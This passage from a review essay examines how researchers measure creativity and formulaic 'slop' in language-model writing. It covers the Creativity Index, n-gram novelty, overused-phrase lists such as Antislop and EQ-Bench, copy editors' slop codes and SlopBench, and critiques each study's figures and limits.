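Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *AI as Humanity’s Salieri*, used this engine to estimate how much of a text someone could assemble from fragments already on the web. For a minimum length L,

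L-uniqueness is the fraction of a text's words that are not part of any run of L or more words that also occurs in the corpus.

The Creativity Index is the sum of the L-uniqueness over a range of lengths, commonly 5 to 12. Take Model A's opening, "Elias lit the lamp as the storm rolled in", and suppose the corpus contains "lit the lamp as the storm" but no other long part of the sentence. That run covers six of the nine words, so L-uniqueness is 3/9, or 0.33, when L is 5 or 6. When L is 7, nothing matches and L-uniqueness is 1. The sum over these three lengths is 1.67 out of a possible 3. Longer borrowed runs lower the index more because they match at more values of L.

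The algorithm, called DJ Search, extends a run of words one word at a time until the corpus has no match. It then drops the first word and continues from the same place, because any part of a matching run must also match. This takes at most two searches per word of text. It can also accept near matches, in which the words differ but have similar embeddings. Before scoring older human texts, Lu, Sclar and colleagues removed every document that copied, quoted or cited them, since a famous novel would otherwise match its own text in the corpus.

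The study compared book excerpts, popular modern poems and famous speeches with text by five models, including ChatGPT and OLMo. Each model received an opening sentence by a human author and wrote several paragraphs. When only exact matches were counted, the index was higher for human text than for model text by 52% for novels, 31% for poems and 115% for speeches, an average of 66%. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no significant difference.

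Preference tuning lowered the models' index by 30% when only exact matches counted, but by just 9% when near matches were included. Lu, Sclar and colleagues suspect that tuned models settle into phrasing that raters like. The lower index is compatible with the finding that tuning makes a model's vocabulary more varied, because a text can use many different words and still arrange them in familiar sequences.

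Classic literature scored 22% higher than popular young adult fiction, but this may not mean that the index tracks literary merit. Lu, Sclar and colleagues point out that some classics use older English, which is harder to find on a mostly modern web. *The Hunger Games* also scored 35% higher than *Twilight*, a wider gap than the one between classics and young adult fiction.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, tested the index on sets of creative and uncreative texts. Averaging L-uniqueness instead of summing it, they got 0.72 for human plots and 0.53 for model plots. They had labeled all the human plots creative and all the model plots uncreative, so this shows only that the index can distinguish human plots from model plots. The index did not separate unconventional solutions to practical problems from conventional ones (0.76 against 0.75), or accepted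 research papers from rejected ones (0.71 for both). They conclude that it mainly measures variety of wording. The size of a gap also depends on the range of L, and can differ by a factor of two between ranges of 5 to 7 and 5 to 11.

### Closed training data

The index can detect borrowing only if the corpus contains the text the model copied. If a model memorized a sentence from a licensed book that isn't in the corpus, the search finds nothing and the sentence counts as original. Companies such as OpenAI train their models partly on private data, so those models' scores may be too high, by an unknown amount. Even a match doesn't prove that the model copied a particular document, because the same phrase may occur in many places.

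Lu, Sclar and colleagues' corpus did not cover all of GPT-4's training data, which included private material and web pages up to two years newer. They built a substitute corpus by having three newer open models continue 150,000 sentences from the web. Measured against this corpus, the human index for novels was 30% higher than GPT-4's. But this comparison tests whether GPT-4 writes like other language models, and shows little about how much it takes from human authors.

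A more recent test used the original web corpus. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected readers' ratings of 100 Reddit stories and 100 stories by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Creativity Index barely correlated with the ratings of creativity (0.07), and its correlation with ratings of ten related qualities, such as surprise, was never above 0.11. The corpus is older than all five models, which may have inflated their stories' scores and weakened the correlation.

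### Creativity as novelty plus appropriateness

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, tested n-gram novelty on individual expressions instead of whole stories. They started with psychology's standard definition of creativity, which requires something to be both novel and appropriate, and split appropriateness in prose into two requirements. An expression must make sense by itself, unlike "he tended at cloud finger", and it must fit its context, unlike "Alice felt great" before a sentence that begins "Despite being sad". They counted an expression as creative if a reader judged that it was novel, made sense and fit its context.

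The human texts were 50 passages of about 400 words from fiction in the *New Yorker*. Two open models, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo and the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2, each wrote 25 passages from one-sentence summaries of the human passages, in the original author's style. Saakyan and colleagues recruited 26 professional writers through leading graduate writing programs and a freelancing site, and three of them read each passage.

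Software split the passages at punctuation marks and highlighted about half of the resulting expressions for the writers to rate. The writers could also mark other expressions as creative. They made 8,618 annotations of 2,783 highlighted expressions, including those from a small follow-up with newer models.

The writers' agreement on novelty had a kappa of 0.78, which corresponds to raw agreement of 89% because this version of kappa assumes that chance agreement is 50%. But the writers called only about 7% of the expressions novel, and two people who each marked 7% at random would agree 87% of the time. Saakyan and colleagues chose this version because ordinary kappa can be misleading when a label is rare. Still, these figures imply that when one writer called an expression novel, another agreed only about one time in five, so the labels reflect individual readers' reactions more than a consensus.

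To measure n-gram novelty, the software took each word in an expression, found the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the training data, and looked up how often the word follows that run. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of these probabilities, so two words with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 have a perplexity of 4. Rarer sequences have higher perplexity. Saakyan and colleagues took the logarithm of perplexity and expressed it in standard deviations, which measure how widely the scores spread around their average.

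Each additional standard deviation of n-gram novelty nearly doubled the odds (a factor of 1.96) that a writer would judge an expression creative. If an average expression had a 5% chance, one a standard deviation more novel would have about a 9% chance. N-gram novelty is therefore a real but weak signal of creativity. Writers judged the most novel quarter of expressions "not creative" about 91% of the time, and 79% of these expressions received no "creative" judgment from any writer.

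The 91% figure is high partly because creative expressions are rare. If 7% of all judgments were positive, even a perfect measure that put every one of them in its top quarter would have 72% negative judgments there. N-gram novelty still does much worse than that.

The measure also misses creative expressions made of common word sequences. About 25% of the creative expressions had below-average novelty, and 8% were in the lowest quarter. The true shares may be higher, because the software selected expressions with unusual sequences and writers had to find many of the others themselves.

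One of these low-scoring expressions, from a *New Yorker* story, is "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers," which scored 1.5 standard deviations below the average. "The bottom of the heart" is close to a cliché, but here it literally means the physical bottom of the organ. The writer who marked the sentence as creative praised the bodily metaphor and how it foreshadows later events. Both effects depend on what the words mean and where they come in the story, which the frequency of word sequences doesn't capture.

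OLMo-2's phrase "each word spoken a thread in the slow weaving of trust" scored 2.1 standard deviations above the average for n-gram novelty. A writer said it didn't fit its context and mixed metaphors. The exact sequence may be rare, but trust as something woven is a familiar image, and n-gram novelty counts new wording whether or not the image is new.

### Why novel phrases fit less well

Saakyan and colleagues also tested whether more novel expressions fit their context less well, excluding any that made no sense on their own. Novelty had no measurable effect on fit in the human passages. Each additional standard deviation of novelty lowered the odds that an expression fit by about 16% for OLMo and 38% for OLMo-2. Only OLMo-2's trend clearly differed from the human one.

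At average novelty, OLMo-2's expressions were more likely to fit their context than those in the *New Yorker* passages. According to the fitted model, they were less likely to fit only when novelty was about 0.9 standard deviations or more above the average.

The study doesn't establish why. One likely reason is that a person usually chooses a strange phrase for its effect in a particular scene, while a model may produce one because it randomly sampled an unlikely token. The model then has to continue from that token whether or not it suits the scene. More unusual phrases are more likely to have begun this way.

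Editing could also explain this contrast. *New Yorker* authors and editors have presumably cut many odd phrases that didn't work, whereas the models' passages were first drafts. Having writers rate unedited human drafts would help separate these explanations.

In the follow-up, GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 each wrote five passages, and four of the writers rated them. For both models, the odds that an expression was creative were about half the odds for human writing, close to the results for the two OLMo models. One of GPT-5's characters speaks "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", a phrase that one writer thought did not fit its context.

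Ten passages are too few to show how far behind the models were. The 95% confidence intervals for the odds ratios run from below 0.3 to 0.94, so the gap could be very large or slight. The ten passages were also in a different batch from the human passages they were compared with. More novel expressions again tended to fit less well, but the difference from human text was not statistically significant. Saakyan and colleagues could only estimate novelty for these models because they had no access to the training data. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

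### An LLM judge against the Creativity Index

Saakyan and colleagues then tested whether language models could identify the expressions that the writers had called novel. Given a few examples, GPT-5 reached an F1 of about 41 out of 100, compared with about 10 for random selection. It was much worse at finding expressions that didn't fit, scoring 13.5 compared with 2.3 for random selection.

They also tested how well GPT-5's judgments and the Creativity Index predict which passages experts prefer. They used an existing set of 450 comparisons in which three expert writers had chosen between two imitations of a famous author, one by a trained writer and one by a language model. The experts tended to prefer passages in which GPT-5 found more novel expressions per word (odds ratio 1.88) and passages with a higher Creativity Index (odds ratio 1.66). Adding the index to GPT-5's count did not significantly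 improve the predictions.

GPT-5's advantage was small, and the test has a confound. Every pair contained one human passage and one model passage. If the experts usually preferred the human one, a measure could predict their choices just by distinguishing human writing from machine writing. The Creativity Index does this well enough that Lu, Sclar and colleagues propose it as a detector of machine text. Pairs of human-written passages would better test whether either measure identifies good writing.

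### Combining originality and quality

Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, addressed the problem of novel nonsense by including quality in the score. Originality, o, is the share of a text's n-grams that don't occur in the model's training data. Quality, q, is a rating by GPT-4o, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The combined score is their harmonic mean:

novelty = 2 × o × q / (o + q).

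A text needs both originality and quality to have a high harmonic mean of the two. For example, a garbled story with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0.18.

They tested open models on children's stories, lines of poetry and practical problems, with 250 prompts for each. These are the results for poetry, using sequences of five words:

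| Source | Quality | Originality | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference lines | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 7B, base model | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| OLMo 7B, tuned | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

The combined scores are averages over individual outputs, so they differ from the harmonic means of the other two columns. The tuned model's poetry appears about as good as the human lines and far more original. But any human lines already on the web may have been in the training data, where they would match their own copies, lowering their originality scores. Lu, Sclar and colleagues removed copies of the human texts from their corpus to avoid this.

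For stories, the combined scores were 0.50 for the reference texts, 0.48 for the base model and 0.55 for the tuned model. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the collection of simple children's stories that the references came from, so these scores don't compare the models with human fiction.

The tuned OLMo model was more original than its base model on all three tasks, whereas Lu, Sclar and colleagues found that tuning lowered the Creativity Index. Padmakumar and colleagues, who compared only one pair of models, suggest that the results may differ because they searched the models' own training data instead of a general web corpus.

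The combined score is most useful for judging attempts to make a model more original. As Padmakumar and colleagues raised OLMo's temperature from 0.5 to 2.0, originality kept rising, but the combined score rose and then fell as the text deteriorated. Asking the tuned model for novel stories reduced their quality from 0.85 to 0.78 and barely changed the combined score. However, GPT-4o's ratings are only a rough guide to quality. On stories, ratings from a smaller version of GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.53 with human ratings.

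In a revised version of the paper, *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, Padmakumar and colleagues added OLMo-2 models and improved how they rated quality. Their conclusions became more favorable to the models. Only some base models now scored below human writing, and larger models and tuned models scored higher because their output was of higher quality. Replacing OLMo with OLMo-2 at the same size raised originality.

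Even the combined score counts a paraphrase as original, so the reworded sentence about an elderly warden and his lantern would probably score well on both parts. *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* proposes searching the training data for passages with similar meanings instead of identical words. *GENIE* (2026) uses questions specific to the prompt to identify a text's features, then compares them with those of a chosen population of responses. Paraphrasing has little effect on its scores, but they depend on the population chosen, since a lighthouse keeper called Elias would be unusual in recent novels but very common in stories by language models.

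## Lists of overused phrases

Lists of overused phrases rank words and phrases by how much more often models use them than people do. They therefore penalize clichés of machine writing that measures of n-gram novelty reward because few people have written them.

To build a list, researchers have a model write many stories, count the words and short phrases, divide each rate by the rate in human text, and rank the results. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, define the ratio for a pattern p as

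ρ(p) = f_model(p) / f_human(p),

where f is the pattern's frequency. Suppose a model uses a phrase 40 times per million words, and a human corpus of 10 million words contains it once. The human rate is 0.1 per million, so the ratio is 400. If one more person had happened to use the phrase, the ratio would be 200. If nobody had, the formula would divide by zero.

Paech and colleagues generated 2,000 stories per model from Reddit writing prompts. Their human rates for single words came from wordfreq, a published table of word frequencies. For phrases, they used Reddit fiction and books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly old works. They dropped common words before counting phrases, so "heart hammered ribs" stands for phrases like "his heart hammered against his ribs". These were some of the highest ratios for gemma-3-12b, an open model from Google:

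| Word or phrase | Ratio to human rate |
|---|---|
| Elara | 85,513 |
| unsettlingly | 3,833 |
| shimmered | 2,882 |
| stammered | 2,043 |
| heart hammered ribs | 1,192 |
| voice trembling slightly | 731 |
| said voice devoid | 693 |
| felt profound sense | 550 |

The ratio of 85,513 for "Elara", a name that Olmo 3 also favors, depends heavily on how rare the name is in human writing. Even if one in every hundred words of Gemma's stories were "Elara", that ratio would mean people use the name about once per 8.5 million words. A high ratio also doesn't mean that readers will notice the word. If a model uses a word once per million words and people use it once per billion, the ratio is 1,000, but a reader would see the word only about once in ten novels' worth of the model's fiction.

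Patterns that never occur in the human corpus need a separate rule. The settings that Paech and colleagues published for a list of 2,000 patterns reserve 480 places for patterns with no human uses and 1,520 for patterns with a measurable ratio. *SlopBench* instead gives any listed phrase that is missing from its human corpus a fixed score of 50 out of 100 when a model uses it.

A single strange text can also distort the counts. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, collected 21.5 million tokens of Czech text from various models. One Gemini model broke down mid-text and repeated "proti" ("against") so many times that four in a row became one of the ten most common four-word sequences in the collection. When Paech and colleagues compare models, they guard against this by counting only patterns that appear in answers to at least three different prompts.

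The comparison covered 67 models, with a list of the 120 most overused words and another of the 40 most overused three-word phrases (trigrams) for each. "Flickered" was on 98.5% of the word lists, and "voice barely whisper", from "voice barely above a whisper", was on 68.7% of the phrase lists. One Mistral model used that phrase 62 times, and "eyes never leaving" 102 times, in answers to 96 prompts. The lists were more alike within a family of models than between families, so a list built from one company's models may miss words and phrases that another company's models overuse.

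### The EQ-Bench Slop-Score

Paech also runs EQ-Bench, a set of leaderboards best known for ranking models' creative writing with an LLM judge. Its Slop-Score combines several counts into one number. Materzok (2026), in *Output-Space Search*, describes how it works. The software compares a story with fixed lists of overused words and trigrams. It also looks for contrasts of the form "not X, but Y", first by matching text patterns and then by checking the words' parts of speech. The formula is

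Slop-Score = 0.60 × listed words + 0.25 × contrasts + 0.15 × listed trigrams,

and a higher score means more formulaic writing. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, a review dated October 2026, list the same three components.

The choice of weights can change which of two stories ranks as more formulaic. Suppose each component runs from 0 to 100. A story with 60 for listed words and 0 for everything else gets a Slop-Score of 36. A story with 20 for words, 80 for contrasts and 20 for trigrams gets 35, so it ranks as slightly less formulaic. A reader tired of contrasts like "It wasn't a lighthouse, it was a promise" would probably disagree. With equal weights, the first story would score 20 and the second 40.

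Materzok's experiment offers some evidence that the score measures formulaic writing. He trained a small Qwen model to write stories at requested positions in a simplified embedding space with three axes. The first axis pointed toward the kind of story Qwen3 writes by default. Across about 7,000 stories, the Slop-Score correlated at 0.56 with position on that axis, and at only −0.04 and −0.11 with position on the other two. Scores tended to rise as stories got closer to Qwen3's default, but position on the axis accounted for only about 31% of the variation. All the stories came from one small model, so the result doesn't show that the score ranks different models correctly. Materzok treats the score as a stand-in for templated wording and says explicitly that it isn't a measure of general quality.

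### "A testament to the"

For the English half of their project, Milička and colleagues took 500 samples of British writing in many genres, all from before ChatGPT, and had each model continue the first 500 words of each sample. The phrase "testament to" appeared 222 times per million words in the models' continuations and 7 times per million in the human corpus, a ratio of about 32. The longer "a testament to the" appeared 163 times per million in the models' text and never in the human corpus.

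The human corpus has only about a million words, so its count of zero doesn't mean that people never use the phrase. If they used it 3 times per million words on average, a corpus of that size would still contain no examples of it about 5% of the time. Even at that rate, the models would be using it 54 times as often as people do.

The phrase was common in instruction-tuned models from several companies but rare or absent in base models. This suggests that models acquire it after pretraining, unlike the grammatical templates that Shaib and colleagues traced to pretraining text. Milička and colleagues suggest that developers train new models on text from existing ones, which would spread the phrase between companies. They didn't test this, but it is plausible. Two other models, for instance, wrote the example answers used to train Olmo 3.

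The comparison is limited because it includes only two base models and the instructions differed. The base models continued the text, while the tuned models were told to write at least 5,000 words in the same style. A model that has to write that much may pad the passage with stock phrases.

### Genre and context

An overuse ratio depends as much on the human text as on the model's. Wordfreq covers general language, including news, web pages and subtitles. "Nodded", "murmured" and "whispered" were each on more than two thirds of the 67 word lists, but such words are naturally more common in fiction, so many human novelists would also seem to overuse them compared with wordfreq. "Containment" and "addendum" were on about three quarters of the lists, which seems to reflect particular prompts more than a general tendency.

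The phrase ratios are fairer because their baseline is largely fiction. However, Gutenberg's books are mostly old, and some modern expressions may be rare in them for reasons unrelated to AI. *SlopBench* had a similar problem with em dashes. Its human-written emails, blog posts, tweets and chat messages contained almost none, so every model seemed to use far too many. The same models might look normal compared with published novels, where em dashes are common.

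Even a perfect baseline can't show whether a phrase belongs where it is. Wu and colleagues define a verbal tic as a recurring expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need". A word count doesn't distinguish "the lamp flickered", which may describe an important event in a lighthouse story, from "something flickered in her eyes", which is usually filler. Likewise, "It was not the storm that put out the lamp but the keeper" would raise the Slop-Score even if it were the story's twist.

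A method for suppressing listed words can allow some legitimate uses. Paech and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for an essay on tapestry weaving when "tapestry" is on the list. After "The art of", the model assigns "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the runner-up, "Mural", 0.0005. Their software can apply a soft ban that divides the probability of "Tapestry" by 100. The word is still about 20 times as likely as "Mural", so the model writes it anyway. A program that scores finished text doesn't have these probabilities, so it will count every "tapestry" in the essay as slop unless someone adds an exception.

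Lists also miss reworded clichés. A list that includes "her voice barely above a whisper" won't catch "her voice scarcely louder than a breath", although it is the same gesture. When lists do include variants, one habit can take up several places, as with "flickered", "flicker" and "flickering", the three most widely shared words. Habits of sentence structure are even harder to list, though some tools try. *Slop Guard* (2026), a program that checks AI-assisted prose, uses a catalog of structural patterns as well as word lists.

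### How lists age

"Delve" and "tapestry" were for years the best-known signs of AI writing. In 2026, *SlopBench* tested 18 models on emails, essays, social posts and workplace chat. In all four, the median model used "delve", "tapestry" and "hope this email finds you" no more often than people did. This is the best evidence that lists go out of date, but it is weaker evidence for fiction, which wasn't tested, and a word like "tapestry" is unlikely to appear in some of these tasks anyway. The study also didn't give older models the same tasks, so it can't show how far the rates have fallen.

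The patterns people complain about have changed too. *LLM cliché highlighter* (Willison, 2026) introduced a tool in July 2026 that flags ten common patterns in model writing, including the phrases "sit with that" and "you already know" and chains like "no fluff, no filler, no jargon". A score based on "delve" would not count any of these.

A fixed list of overused phrases favors newer models, whose habits it may not include. A model's habits can also change without a change of name. Wu and colleagues report that in September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced one of its models with a less repetitive version and kept the old name. Researchers can build a new list for each model, as Paech and colleagues do, but scores from different lists aren't directly comparable.

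Human writing also changes, partly because of the models. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate by Kobak and colleagues that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. If a human baseline includes such text, the words that models overuse will look more typical of human writing than they are. A baseline from before ChatGPT avoids this problem but gradually becomes outdated.

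### What happened when models stopped using the phrases

If listed phrases make writing worse, removing them should improve it. Paech and colleagues tested four ways of removing them from Gemma's stories, using lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns:

- Token banning blocks the first token of each listed pattern. This can also block innocent words, since a ban on "catatonic" may rule out every word that starts with the token "cat".
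- The Antislop sampler waits until the model has written a listed pattern, then goes back to where it began and draws a different token.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference tuning, trains the model to prefer an alternative token at the point where a listed pattern would begin.
- Final token preference optimization (FTPO), their own method, does the same with several alternatives at once and limits how much the rest of the model changes.

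GPT-5 rated 1,000 stories from each version on spelling, formatting, coherence, consistency, repetition and overall quality. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4 rated much longer stories of about 30,000 tokens. A third score combined several measures of word variety, including distinct-n, with a correction for length and the original model set at 100. These are the results for the two training methods:

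| Version of Gemma | Reduction in listed patterns | Quality (GPT-5) | Long stories (Claude Sonnet 4) | Variety of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO, 4,000 patterns | 90% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO, 4,000 patterns | 81% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 |
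| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

The sampler removed every listed pattern, and its stories scored slightly higher than the original model's. Token banning reduced quality the most. With 8,000 patterns banned, quality fell to 28 out of 100, and the stories became repetitive, misspelled and incoherent.

With the longest list, FTPO and DPO removed nearly the same share of the patterns, but their stories differed by 13 points in quality and 21 points in variety of words. Counting listed phrases alone would have made the two models look about equally good. Paech and colleagues also tested FTPO with one of its safeguards switched off. The resulting model would score very well on a count of listed patterns, since it used 98% fewer of them, but its quality score was 19.6 because it had started repeating single words.

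The drop in quality under DPO seems to come from how hard the training pushed the model, not from the absence of the phrases. With a gentler setting and a list of 1,000 patterns, DPO removed about 75% of the patterns and lowered quality by less than 1%.

More surprisingly, the stories improved little even when the removal went well. Gemma gained at most 1.1 points from FTPO. A Mistral model's score rose from 72.9 to 74.6 after it lost 89% of its listed patterns, and a Llama model's fell from 64.3 to 63.2 after it lost 66%. Paech and colleagues say that slop degrades output quality, but these results give that claim little support.

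One possible explanation is that stock phrases do little harm to a story. Another is that the test couldn't detect the harm. GPT-5 rated each story separately, but a phrase like "a voice barely above a whisper" becomes annoying only when it recurs across many stories. Four of the six criteria also concern errors or consistency, which stock phrases hardly affect. A better test would have people read ten stories from each version and rate the whole set. Paech and colleagues call for human raters to check their quality results.

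The reductions in the table also cover only patterns already on the list. A model could replace old clichés with new ones, as happened with banned character names, and still show a 92% reduction. Paech and colleagues' software can rebuild the list after the first round of bans to catch replacements, but their published settings for the 2,000-pattern list add no new patterns in later rounds.

Some evidence points against wholesale replacement. When Paech and colleagues grouped models and human authors by their most overused words and phrases, an FTPO version of Gemma was closer to the human authors than any other model they tested. Researchers could measure how much replacement occurred by building a new list from the treated model's stories and checking whether its highest ratios are lower than before.

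## What readers mean by slop

A count of stock phrases measures slop only if stock phrases are what readers object to. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 experts in fields such as language technology, writing and linguistics to define slop and list its main characteristics. Eight of the experts had not come across the word in connection with AI before.

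Shaib and colleagues grouped the answers by recurring fault and had professional copy editors try out the groupings on sample texts. The final scheme has seven codes under three themes.

| Theme | Code | Fault | Experts who mentioned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information utility | Density | Many words that say little | 5 |
| Information utility | Relevance | Content that doesn't serve the question or purpose | 9 |
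| Information quality | Factuality | False, invented or misleading claims | 7 |
| Information quality | Bias | A one-sided view, or no point of view where the text needs one | 2 |
| Style quality | Structure | Repetition, or formulaic patterns | 7 for repetition, 2 for patterns |
| Style quality | Coherence | Poor organization that makes the text hard to follow | 6 |
| Style quality | Tone | Wordy, unnatural or needlessly complex language, or a voice that doesn't suit the occasion | 1 to 5 for each part |

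The editors' guide gives "The earthen area that formerly held the puddle was now dry" as an example of a fault of tone, because most people would say that the puddle had dried up. Its example of a fault of relevance is an answer that lists the health benefits of running when someone has asked how to run a faster marathon. Bias has an unusual meaning here, since the experts who raised it mostly complained of too little opinion, as in a film review that gives the budget and the star rating but no judgment of the film.

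Repetition makes up only part of one code. The experts mentioned irrelevance most often, and a measure of repetition can't detect it, because irrelevant text can still have original, varied wording.

### Three editors, the same texts

Shaib and colleagues then applied the codes to 150 news articles and 100 short answers to search queries. Journalists wrote some of the articles, and models wrote the others from real headlines, sometimes with instructions to avoid the obvious signs of AI. Three copy editors, each with at least 15 years' experience, read the texts. For each text, an editor first decided whether it was slop overall, then highlighted the faulty passages and labeled each with one or more codes. All three editors read 45 of the articles and 10 of the answers so that their judgments could be compared.

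The editors agreed on whether a text was slop overall about as often as chance would predict. Cohen's kappa for the three pairs of editors was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. Shaib and colleagues caution that kappa can look poor when a label is uncommon, and they also report Gwet's AC1, which was 0.07, 0.16 and 0.21. AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of texts that the two editors call slop. But the editors applied the label to 36% of texts on average, so it wasn't very uncommon. At that rate, both statistics imply that two editors agreed on only about 50% to 60% of the texts. Agreement was somewhat better for news alone, where the highest kappa was 0.29.

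The editors seemed to agree much more about which passages were at fault. Depending on the pair, between 64% and 80% of what one editor highlighted overlapped with the other's highlights. These figures probably overstate their agreement, because the calculation counts passages that neither editor marked as perfect agreement, and the editors left most of each article unmarked. They also marked very different amounts, with one editor highlighting roughly 50 words and another roughly 220 in articles that averaged 871 words.

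Agreement on individual codes has a similar weakness. AC1 was 0.75 for factuality and 0.73 for bias, but 0.24 for both relevance and tone. Cohen's kappa was below 0.2 for every code, which suggests that the high AC1 values mostly come from texts where both editors found no such fault.

Texts with more highlighted passages were more likely to be labeled slop, with a correlation of 0.70 for news and 0.51 for short answers. Across all the texts, each of the seven codes significantly predicted the label, most strongly relevance, density and tone. The significant codes were relevance, density, tone, coherence and bias for news, and factuality and structure for short answers.

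Repetition and formulaic patterns, which fall under structure, did not significantly predict which news articles the editors called slop. This weakens the case for slop scores based on repetition, although the editors judged each article separately and so couldn't consider repetition across articles.

The procedure may also have strengthened the link between the codes and the label. The editors first judged whether an article was slop, and the written guide asked them to highlight passages if they said yes. An editor who has just called an article slop has a reason to look for evidence. If editors marked passages first, the marks could influence the verdict instead. Comparing the two orders would show how much the order matters.

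The editors didn't all mean the same thing by "slop." For news, one editor's verdicts were associated with low density, irrelevance, factual errors and bias. Another's were significantly associated only with low density, and the third's weren't significantly associated with any code. The editors attributed their differences to editing style, which suggests that the disagreement reflects taste more than carelessness.

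### Predicting the editors' verdicts

Shaib and colleagues tried to predict the slop label with simple statistical models and several sets of features. One set described only grammar, such as the mix of parts of speech, the depth of sentence trees and the share of passive verbs. Another described words and punctuation. A third contained existing measures matched to the codes, including compression ratios, syntactic templates and readability formulas.

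The results are AUROC scores, which give the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen text labeled slop higher than a randomly chosen text without the label. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Grammar alone did best on the combined data, at 0.64 with one statistical method and 0.68 with the other. At 0.68, the model would still put about one pair in three in the wrong order.

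The success of the grammar features is interesting because readers rarely notice grammar consciously, but the result may not hold up. On news alone, the existing measures did best, and with so few texts and such noisy labels, the ranking of the feature sets could easily change again. The features also leave out much of what the editors were judging, because three of the five codes that predicted the label for news have no reliable automatic measure.

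LLM judges did no better. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini received the same guide as the editors, with its definitions and examples, but their kappas with the human labels were only 0.01, −0.01 and 0.03. They called between 3% and 8% of texts slop, while people applied the label to about a third. When GPT-5 called a text slop, the human label matched 38% of the time, hardly more often than if GPT-5 had picked texts at random.

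Shaib and colleagues conclude that language models do this task poorly. The models' leniency supports that conclusion, but the kappas add little to it, because the editors agreed with each other hardly any better, and no judge can reliably match labels that vary from editor to editor.

Less than a fifth of the text that GPT-5 highlighted as faulty matched the editors' highlights, even though the editors agreed with each other more on highlights than on verdicts. Giving it examples of correct answers barely helped. When GPT-5 looked for one fault at a time, it found a problem in 80% of the articles, close to the editors' 82%, but it marked many short passages while the editors marked fewer, longer ones. The explanations from o3-mini focused on wordiness and seldom mentioned coherence or tone. A small Qwen model trained on the editors' highlights did better than GPT-5, though only about a third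 of what it marked was right.

### Slop as four counts

Another approach is to set aside the broad meaning and count a few habits that anyone can check. *SlopBench*, published in September 2026 by Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh of the email software company Slashy, does this for 18 models. Each model did 112 tasks in email, essays, social posts and workplace chat up to ten times each, which produced 19,928 texts. The benchmark has four axes, each scored from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more slop.

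Length inflation measures how far a model exceeds the word limit for a task. A reply within the limit counts as 0, and one that is 50% too long counts as 0.5. The score is the average of these values times 100, capped at 100. Three replies of 90, 100 and 150 words to a task with a 100-word limit would score about 17.

Repeated openers are the only axis that compares a model's answers with each other. For each task, the software finds the most common first five words and the share p of the N answers that begin with them. In essence, the score is

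100 × (p − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N).

The formula subtracts 1/N because even a model that never repeats itself has a p of 1/N. If seven out of ten emails begin with the same five words, the score is 100 × (0.7 − 0.1) / 0.9, or about 67. The match must be exact, so an opener that changes "Thanks" to "Thank you" counts as different.

Paragraph rhythm compares how much paragraph lengths vary in the model's texts and in human ones. The software calculates the standard deviation of paragraph lengths in each text, then averages the results separately for the model and for people. If the average is 20 words for people and 15 for the model, the model's paragraph lengths vary 25% less and the score is 25.

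The fourth axis counts 16 listed constructions, such as "reach out" and "not X but Y". A construction scores 0 if the model uses it no more often than people do, and 100 if the model uses it at least three times as often. Across 64 combinations of construction and type of writing, the typical model scored 0 in 33, 100 in 15, and between 0 and 100 in only one.

The overall score is

0.35 × length + 0.30 × openers + 0.20 × rhythm + 0.15 × constructions,

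calculated for each type of writing and then averaged. Roongta and colleagues chose these weights themselves and did not fit them to readers' judgments. The table shows five of the 18 models. The ranks are 95% intervals, with 1 for the most slop.

| Model | Overall | Rank | Length | Openers | Rhythm | Constructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 40.6 | 1 | 4.7 | 91.2 | 6.1 | 43.2 |
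| Claude Fable 5 | 35.6 | 2–3 | 17.8 | 65.8 | 6.9 | 35.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.7 | 3–8 | 2.7 | 72.3 | 13.7 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.8 | 8–18 | 19.2 | 24.8 | 1.2 | 43.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 21.1 | 16–18 | 8.0 | 32.2 | 12.6 | 35.5 |

Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K2.6 are near opposite ends of the ranking but have the same score for listed constructions. Most of the gap between them comes from how often each one opens with the same words. Scores vary far more on that axis than on the other three, so it has the most influence on the order.

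Some of that repetition is normal email etiquette. In most of the email tasks, the most common opener was a greeting to the person named in the prompt. When Roongta and colleagues removed greetings and headings and rescored the texts, every model's score for openers fell by 1 to 9 points, but the overall ranking hardly changed. Mistral Large's score fell only from 91.2 to 90.0.

### An unstable ranking

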